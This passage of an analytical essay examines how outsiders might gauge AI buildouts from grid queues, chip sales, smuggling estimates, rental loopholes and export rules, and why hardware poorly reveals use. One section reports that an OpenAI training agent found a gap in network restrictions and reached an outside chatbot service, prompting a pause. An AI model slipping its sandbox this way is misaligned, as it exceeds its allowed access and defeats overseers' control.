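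A minimum payment works the same way over a longer period. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved terms that require new large data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Once requests carried this commitment, the apparent demand from data centers fell by more than half, from about 30 gigawatts to 13 by the utility's count.

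Texas now has stricter rules too. Kahrl and Frick quote one that bars planners from counting a large customer's demand until the customer has signed an interconnection agreement and made the required disclosures and financial commitments.

Some doubt remains even when companies make financial commitments. American Electric Power reported that its Texas utility had contracts for 41 gigawatts of new load through 2030, nearly 90% of it for data centers. This one utility's contracted load equals half of the record June demand for the whole ERCOT grid. American Electric Power warned that the timing depends on available resources. Deposits can also force a serious but poorly funded company to withdraw, while a rich one can afford to reserve power it may not need.

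### Slowdowns without a strategic cause

Abbott's order also stopped ERCOT from approving new data-center connections until the audit was complete. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) attributes the pause to a public backlash against the pace of construction. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

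In November 2026, voters in other states also sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

The halt in approvals in Texas did not show that American companies had lost faith in AI or that Washington had decided to hold back, though a foreign analyst might have read it that way. Hyperscalers were spending more than ever at the time. Residents object to higher bills whether AI will be a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology, so a slowdown they cause has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

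A government's response to local opposition might reveal more about its beliefs. If Washington overrode these votes, citing national security, that would suggest it considered the data centers strategically vital, although it might also be protecting a profitable industry.

### China and the Gulf

Outsiders see less of this process in China. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all of the network, and neither publishes a queue like ERCOT's. The government releases figures on electricity use by sector, which can show that computing is growing but not where. Some provincial authorities also post their reviews of large projects' energy use, which can include a data center's name and expected electricity consumption.

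New power plants are a poor guide to Chinese data centers because China adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year for the whole economy. Where the grid has power to spare, a new data center may need only a substation and a short power line. An observer would then get less warning of it than in Texas, where the wait for power can last years.

Gulf governments own or control most of the utilities in their countries and often invest in the data centers too. Developers therefore have less reason to file the same project with several competing utilities, so demand in official plans may be less inflated than in American grid queues. Public tenders for power plants also show years in advance that supply will grow. But they rarely show which customer will use the electricity, so outsiders depend heavily on announcements, and announced schedules can slip, as Khazna's in Ajman did by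 more than a year.

### Early and verifiable, but not diagnostic

Grid requests give the longest lead time, but most of the projects behind them are never built. For nuclear programs, the Wohlstetters and Jones proposed counting warning time only from when the evidence is reliable. By that standard, an observer of data centers has to wait for a large deposit, a contract or a substation. These still give perhaps one to four years' notice, much better than the eight months that the cooling towers gave at Google's Omaha site.

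A data center's demand for power becomes easier to verify as the project advances. At first, the only evidence is the developer's statement that it wants power. A deposit shows that the developer will risk money, and observers can photograph a substation once it is built. When the site is running, the utility's meter measures its power use precisely, but a foreign government can't see the readings without the utility's help or a spy.

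Power contracts are poor evidence of whether AI will be a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. A company that hopes to build a decisive weapon would sign the same contract as one that rents out computers, so even perfect records of every electricity meter in Texas would leave the analyst's estimate at about 22%.

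## What chip sales, imports and smuggling show

Permits and photographs can show how much computing power a data center might hold, but the center can't train or run AI models until it has chips. Outsiders can estimate total production of AI chips fairly well because so few companies make them. Tracing where the chips go is much harder, because each one passes through several companies, and often several countries, before anyone uses it.

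### From wafer to data center

Factories print processors onto thin silicon discs called wafers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, a step called CoWoS. No other company can yet do this at a comparable scale.

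Nvidia and other designers sell the packaged chips, often to firms such as Dell and Supermicro that build them into servers. The servers then go to a data center, sometimes through a distributor in another country.

| Step | Record it leaves | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Making processors and memory, packaging | Orders and output at a few factories | The manufacturers and their customers; others see company totals |
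| Sale by the chip designer | Quarterly revenue | Anyone |
| Server assembly | Invoices and shipping papers | The companies, and investigators with legal powers |
| Export | Customs declarations and export licenses | Governments; the public mostly sees totals |
| Installation | The data center's inventory | The owner, and sometimes the chip designer |

Governments could in principle count every chip at the factory and track it to its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because there are few factories to watch and a secret factory for leading chips would be too large and complex to build today. Researchers without access to the factories have to estimate the number of chips from revenue.

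### Estimating production

Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia reports earning from AI computing hardware each quarter. It divides this among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price:

*number of chips = revenue from that model / average price*

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had earned $100 billion outside China from 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, or an average of $25,000 each. Someone who assumed a price of $30,000 would have estimated only 3.3 million chips from the same revenue.

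Huang's figures also provide a check on the model. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with Huang's 4 million, and 2.5 million of the newer Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million. The errors nearly cancel, so the combined total was about 2% below his. The check is not fully independent, though, because Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it set its Hopper prices.

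Memory and packaging supplies provide another check on estimates of chip sales. Each chip needs a certain amount of both, so an estimate that implies more packaging than TSMC could supply must be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch estimates the amounts that each leading chip designer used.

By these methods, Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers sold the equivalent of over 10 million H100s in 2025 and about 20 million in all. It thinks the chips it leaves out make up less than 10% of the world's stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that pace held, 2026 sales would be about 25 million H100-equivalents, more than in all earlier years combined. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the second quarter to the third, reaching 2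 million.

These counts are timely but give little warning of new computing capacity. Epoch AI published its third-quarter TPU estimate on November 4, five weeks after the quarter ended, and operators can take weeks or months to install chips after delivery. Power contracts can give more warning because they may be signed years earlier.

### Owners and users

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's figures to work out how many chips have a known owner. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming the buyers, and 3.36 million to other owners, some small companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten present these figures as numbers of chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so they probably measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

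Most of the traced capacity belongs to five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Estimates of the remainder are less certain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which inflated the category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. An observer could have mistaken this error for a hidden stockpile.

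The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company. A foreign government could use these data to compare how many chips Microsoft and Amazon own, but not how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic have. The data also leave out location, so they don't distinguish a server that Microsoft runs in Malaysia from one it runs in Iowa.

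The seller's accounts don't establish where the chips are either. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Companies also often record a sale under the place where they bill the customer. If a firm in Singapore pays for servers and has them sent to Thailand, the sale may appear under Singapore.

### What customs records miss

Customs declarations record the movement of goods, but only in broad categories. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia ships complete systems under the code 8471.50 and AI accelerators under 8473.30. Ordinary computers and computer parts fall under the same headings, so the codes alone can't be used to tell an AI server from a laptop.

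Chips also cross borders inside other products. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so it must import roughly 15% of world output. In 2023 the country reported importing only $40 billion of chips, or 3% of world imports. Most of the rest presumably arrived inside phones, computers and servers.

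More detailed customs codes show AI-related imports more clearly. *Trade in AI-Related Products* used a language model to sort ten-digit American customs codes by whether the products go into building or running AI infrastructure. Those products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports. This is good evidence of a boom, but the category covers much more than chips.

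Epoch AI combines customs records from many countries with estimates of domestic production. It finds that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Investigators can also compare one country's export records with another's import records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers would produce this gap if they hid the destination from Malaysian officials but declared the goods in China, where they have less to hide because selling these chips is legal. The gap could also arise innocently, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries may record only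 the next stop. A Malaysian server sent through Hong Kong could then appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China.

Malaysia's government may know more. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). Outsiders would learn the results only if one of the two governments released them.

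### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate is about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced that total to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the total up for undetected cases, assuming that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, and most likely about a quarter. The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

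The other estimate starts with China's gray market, where sellers advertise and reporters can talk to them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got 700,000 chips.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several Supermicro employees with sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The prosecutors specifically allege in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China in the spring of 2025. No court has yet ruled on the charges. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia cataloged Megaspeed's sites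 and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none are. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion.

In one proven case, a company called Hao Global made a plea deal with prosecutors. The case involved 1,776 H100 chips that are thought to have reached China, less than 1% of the alleged total.

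Inspections don't always prevent diversion. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order that included 2,400 chips. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled.

Other estimates overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. In April 2025, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk projected that smuggling would total 452,000 H100-equivalents through the end of that year. The overlap adds limited support because ChinaTalk started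 from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

In a newer, higher estimate, SemiAnalysis calculates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At roughly 1,000 per megawatt, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, and newer chips would raise the figure. But SemiAnalysis's estimate probably includes chips that arrived in 2026, after Epoch AI's estimate ends.

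C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found evidence of diverted chips in Chinese government records. It searched only six months of records and counted only chips named in them, so its total is a minimum. Public evidence will always miss careful smugglers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding hidden chips mainly through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, with open sources as a supplement.

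### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can also use an Nvidia chip without importing it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a company that could not legally buy a leading chip could still rent time on one in another country. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home (Fortune 2025, recounting a story first reported by the *Wall Street Journal*).

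Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that American cloud companies could have had left after serving American AI labs, so the true amount is probably well below it. Even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power.

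The table adds up China's sources of computing power at around the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 0.3 to 1.6 million |
| Rented abroad | 0.7 to 9 million |
| Total | 2.1 to 11.7 million |

This range makes it harder to rule out countries that have few chips of their own, since they may be renting chips elsewhere. Rented chips would be a poor basis for a secret weapons program, because the owner could cut off access at any time and might notice what the customer was doing. But a company could use them to train a commercial model, which a government could later take over.

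### American rules in December 2026

The United States requires licenses to ship advanced AI chips to China and has repeatedly changed its policy on granting them. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. Exporters can now get licenses for the more powerful H200, but according to Epoch AI's documentation on chip components, they must show that the sale would not reduce supply to American customers.

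Licenses are a poor guide to deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records released by a House committee, covering licenses for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so adding the 879,000 chips to China's total would count approved purchases as deliveries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters anywhere in the world need a license to ship chips that they know will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Data centers that already serve such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or face export restrictions. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires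 licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying American companies operating there. It formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

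*1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per H100*

*12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s*

A customer renting 758 H100s would use less than a megawatt, far too little to notice from a satellite. The rule therefore depends on cloud companies finding out who their customers are and who owns those customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot learn how China uses the chips without such "know your customer" checks. If the new licenses lead cloud companies to keep these records, the US government could have a much better estimate of rentals in 2027, though other governments and the public probably would not.

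The rules may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and predicts a course between the two.

### China's own chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, produced about 600,000 of its 910C chips and 200,000 of the older 910B in 2025, together equivalent to 530,000 H100s, up from 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. Each is equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100, so these add only about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

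The Huawei figures are outside analysts' estimates, since no Chinese chipmaker publishes accounts as detailed as Nvidia's. Cambricon is easier to check because it publishes the number of chips it sells. It is aiming for 500,000 in 2026.

Even rapid growth would leave China far behind the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output will be 1% to 2% of America's. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 77,000 H100 chips, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

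China's future output of AI chips is easier to forecast than its present stock because output depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese factories would need large amounts of this memory to catch up, and three foreign companies make nearly all of it. A sharp rise in Chinese memory production would be an early sign that the forecasts were too low.

### Surges and falls in imports

A sudden rise in chip imports could come from a state racing to build a decisive weapon, from companies with paying customers, or from buyers who expect new export controls. In April 2025, a month before new American controls were due, an observer quoted by Tom's Hardware noticed that Taiwan was sending far more of what looked like AI hardware to Malaysia. He suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat the deadline, or that Malaysian firms might just be processing the goods before sending them elsewhere.

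If an import surge were 90% likely in a superweapon regime and 80% likely in a general-purpose one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, similar to that of the buildout as a whole. An approaching deadline would bring the ratio closer to 1, because it gives every kind of buyer the same reason to hurry. Imports also reflect the same boom as the data centers, so an analyst who already knows about the data centers learns almost nothing more from them.

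A fall in chip sales is just as hard to interpret. China's legal supply of Nvidia chips shrank in 2025, first because the United States restricted the H20 and then because China did. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Smuggled chips and Huawei's production together roughly tripled, from about 340,000 to just over 1 million. Someone who looked only at Nvidia's sales to China might have wrongly concluded that the country was falling out of the race or had lost interest in it.

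The new rule on rentals could cause chip imports and smuggling into China to rise sharply in 2027, even if Chinese companies had no more computing power than before. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule appeared, and thinks Chinese labs may move their training back to China while continuing to run finished models abroad.

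## Why hardware does not reveal what it is used for

Chinese labs could divide their work between countries in this way because training and inference can use much the same chips. An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds therefore still doesn't know what the chips are being used for.

### One cluster, several jobs

Scheduling software in a large data center assigns groups of chips to jobs. To switch a group from serving customers to training, the operator stops sending it requests, clears the finished model from its memory, and loads a training program and data. This can take minutes, and nothing changes outside the building.

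Operators have ordinary reasons to switch chips often between serving customers and research. Customers send fewer requests at night, which frees chips for experiments, and a popular product can require chips that were being used for research. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had taken computing power from research to meet demand for a new image generator.

Training and inference need different networks between chips. Training a leading model requires a fast network joining tens of thousands of chips, because they constantly exchange results. Inference needs fast links only within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model. A site built for training can therefore also run inference for customers, but a site built only for inference may be poorly suited to training. The largest campuses generally have networks fast enough for both.

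Some training also consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, such as coding tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing power. Even with a sensor that recognized inference perfectly, an analyst could mistake this kind of training for serving customers.

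Developers also run their models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. An agent might write code for the next model, start an experiment and analyze the results. The chips run the same kind of computation for this agent as they do for a customer.

### A site of one million H100-equivalents

Suppose a site has one million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 2. Its peak speed is about 1.98 × 10²¹ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of the peak. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, and in that time the site performs:

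*1.98 × 10²¹ × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations*

That is about 300 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

The same site could run a finished model instead. Models produce text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two operations for every weight the model uses, so a model using 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Inference often uses less of a chip's peak speed than training does, because the chip has to keep fetching the weights from memory. At 10% use, the site produces:

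*(1.98 × 10²¹ × 0.10) / (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10⁹ tokens per second*

A site that generates a billion tokens per second could give customers a million 1,000-token answers every second, or run 10 million research agents at once, each producing 100 tokens per second.

The owner could run 100,000 research agents on 1% of the site while the other 99% served paying customers. An outsider could confirm that the site had millions of customers and matching audited revenue, and still miss a research program with far more agents than any AI laboratory has staff.

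How much 100,000 agents would achieve is uncertain, because they would also need chips for their experiments. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power limits frontier research. If the shortage is severe, the owner would have to give research a larger share of the site, but the research would use the same chips.

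### How developers divide their computing power

In the best-known public estimate, Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to inference for customers. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

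If the owner of the illustrative site followed this split, it would use about 710,000 of its H100-equivalents for research and training and 290,000 to serve customers. But the estimate relies partly on press reports, and OpenAI has grown a great deal since 2024. A developer whose sales had risen sharply might now use most of its chips to serve customers. A foreign government that applied the old split to today's data centers could easily be wrong by a factor of two about how much research they support.

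AI developers use some of their computing power to monitor their models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If the system covered 300,000 H100-equivalents of work at the illustrative site, it would need another 60,000. Outsiders would see the developer buying more chips, even though the extra chips were only for monitoring models it already had.

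### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A recent pause at OpenAI gave outsiders an unplanned test of whether a large change in how hardware is used leaves a trace. On September 20, 2026, one of the company's agents was doing a search task in a training run, with access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*.

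The public learned of both the pause and the restart from OpenAI, after a delay. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the pause on September 26, citing a company statement. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the three weeks before that, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought its most advanced training was still paused.

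No one appears to have published a report of the stop or the restart showing up in power data, thermal images or any other sign of hardware use. This is only limited evidence that there were no such signs, because few people outside the utilities could have looked for them. Thermal satellites are still rare, and Texas publishes electricity totals but not the readings of individual data centers. If the pause had idled half of the computers at Abilene, OpenAI's largest Texas site, demand would have fallen by about 400 megawatts, or 0.5% of the grid's record June demand, which a change in the weather can easily cause.

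Hardware can be in heavy use even when training is paused. OpenAI's chips may have stayed busy during its pause, because customers still needed answers from its released models and staff could have given the spare capacity to other work. *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes using OpenAI's strongest models for high-compute tests of the new defenses.

An earlier pause in the summer came to light in the same way, when OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also put its largest training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads had to wait while OpenAI moved them into more secure environments, starting with safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's new procedures,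 staff must immediately pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Most satellites would not pass over the site again until long after such a decision had been made.

These delays would matter if governments ever agreed to pause together. In the week of OpenAI's September announcement, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. A foreign analyst could not have used hardware to check either his statement about national policy or OpenAI's statement about its own laboratory.

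### Equal hardware, unequal capability

Knowing what every chip was doing would still not show how good the resulting model was. One way to see this is to compare hardware with pretraining loss, a measure that developers use internally. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text it has never seen and record how much probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

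*loss = average of −log(probability given to the actual next token)*

Perplexity is the same measure in another form. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain analyzed the figures for the independent evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%.

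Public measures of hardware show no sudden change to match the one in February. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating either trend would have given no reason to expect the February change.

The change may have a fairly ordinary explanation. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and put spare computing power to use. If so, AI systems improving themselves may have contributed little. But hardware would then seem an even poorer guide, because OpenAI would have had many of the chips well before it learned to use them well.

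The size of the break is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

Loss also fails to reflect much of the progress in AI. The same record shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before they answer. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores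 of 127 and 149, respectively.

Those scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate a gap of 22 points equals about a year and a half of progress. Progress sped up at around that time on most of the measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The exception was a set of coding problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

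The two kinds of measure also disagree about 2026, when loss shows a sharp break but the capability indexes don't. On December 5, METR hypothesized that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this is correct, a model's ability depends partly on how many chips its owner lets it use for each question, and the owner can change that number instantly.

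### Better methods on the same chips

Better algorithms and data also let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation required falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but notes that changing some assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this directly on a small scale. They trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from several years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. That is slower than Epoch AI's estimate, but Patel and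 Han's largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, about 600 million times fewer than the 90-day run at the illustrative site. Some improvements help more at large scale, so small tests may miss part of the gain.

A determined state might be able to conceal a data center with 50,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the illustrative site's computing power. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the hidden site could match the large site's original results after about 2.7 years. At tenfold a year it would need 16 months, and at the slower rate in Patel and Han's tests, nearly five years. The large site would be producing better results by then, but a state that wanted only a fixed level of capability would not need to catch up.

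The research that produces these gains can be almost invisible. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading openly available models. Eight H100s fit in one server. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to be sure of an idea, which makes them easier to find. Scher expects researchers to become harder to detect as AI systems take over more of the research, because anyone can copy a program and run it somewhere else.

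### Limiting AI by perplexity

Some developers now want to use these internal measures to slow AI down. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, following Pachocki, who had offered OpenAI's figures as a start. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

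Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. As Lorica summarizes the reply, a limit on loss would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could still use the delay to find better training methods.

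Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A developer might, for instance, leave some material out of pretraining to keep its score worse than the limit, and teach it to the model later. Comparing companies would be difficult even if all were honest because, as Mowshowitz points out, scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens and what data it uses.

A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks perplexity would be a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using chips more efficiently. However, a foreign government can't measure a model's perplexity from a satellite. It would have to trust the developer's figures or get official access to the laboratory. Even then, it would know how capable the model was becoming, but not whether other countries could defend themselves against it.

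### Missile silos and enrichment plants

A missile silo has only a military use, so during the Cold War neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to work out whether the other's silos were commercial. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, and the treaties from SALT I onwards protected this kind of observation by forbidding either side to interfere with it.

Silo counts were also an imperfect measure of threat. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union began putting several warheads on one missile, so the same silo could threaten many more targets. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, set lower limits on launchers for any type of missile tested with multiple warheads. It also barred both sides from putting more warheads on an existing type than they had already tested on it. Together these rules capped the number of targets that a given number of silos could threaten.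 No one knows the equivalent maximum for a data center, because better methods keep increasing what the same chips can do.

Uranium enrichment is a closer analogy to AI because the same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. Much of the enrichment work comes in the early steps, so a plant that has made reactor fuel has already done roughly two-thirds of the work of making weapons-grade material.

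Inspectors can monitor an enrichment plant because its product is physical. They can measure how enriched the uranium is, weigh what enters and leaves, and swab surfaces for particles that remain long after the operator has changed what the plant makes. A data center produces files, and its activity logs are easy to delete or falsify. With an hour's warning, an operator could switch every chip to serving customers before inspectors arrived.

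An AI inspection system would have to monitor use continuously or keep records that the operator could not alter. Inspectors would also need to judge whether a given use was dangerous. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, but there is no comparable threshold at which a trained model becomes a weapon.

### Why ambiguous technology resists agreement

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defense.

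| | Offense and defense look different | Offense and defense look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking is easier** | Aggression is possible, but others get warning | Most dangerous |
| **Defending is easier** | Safest | Tense, but states can become secure without threatening others |

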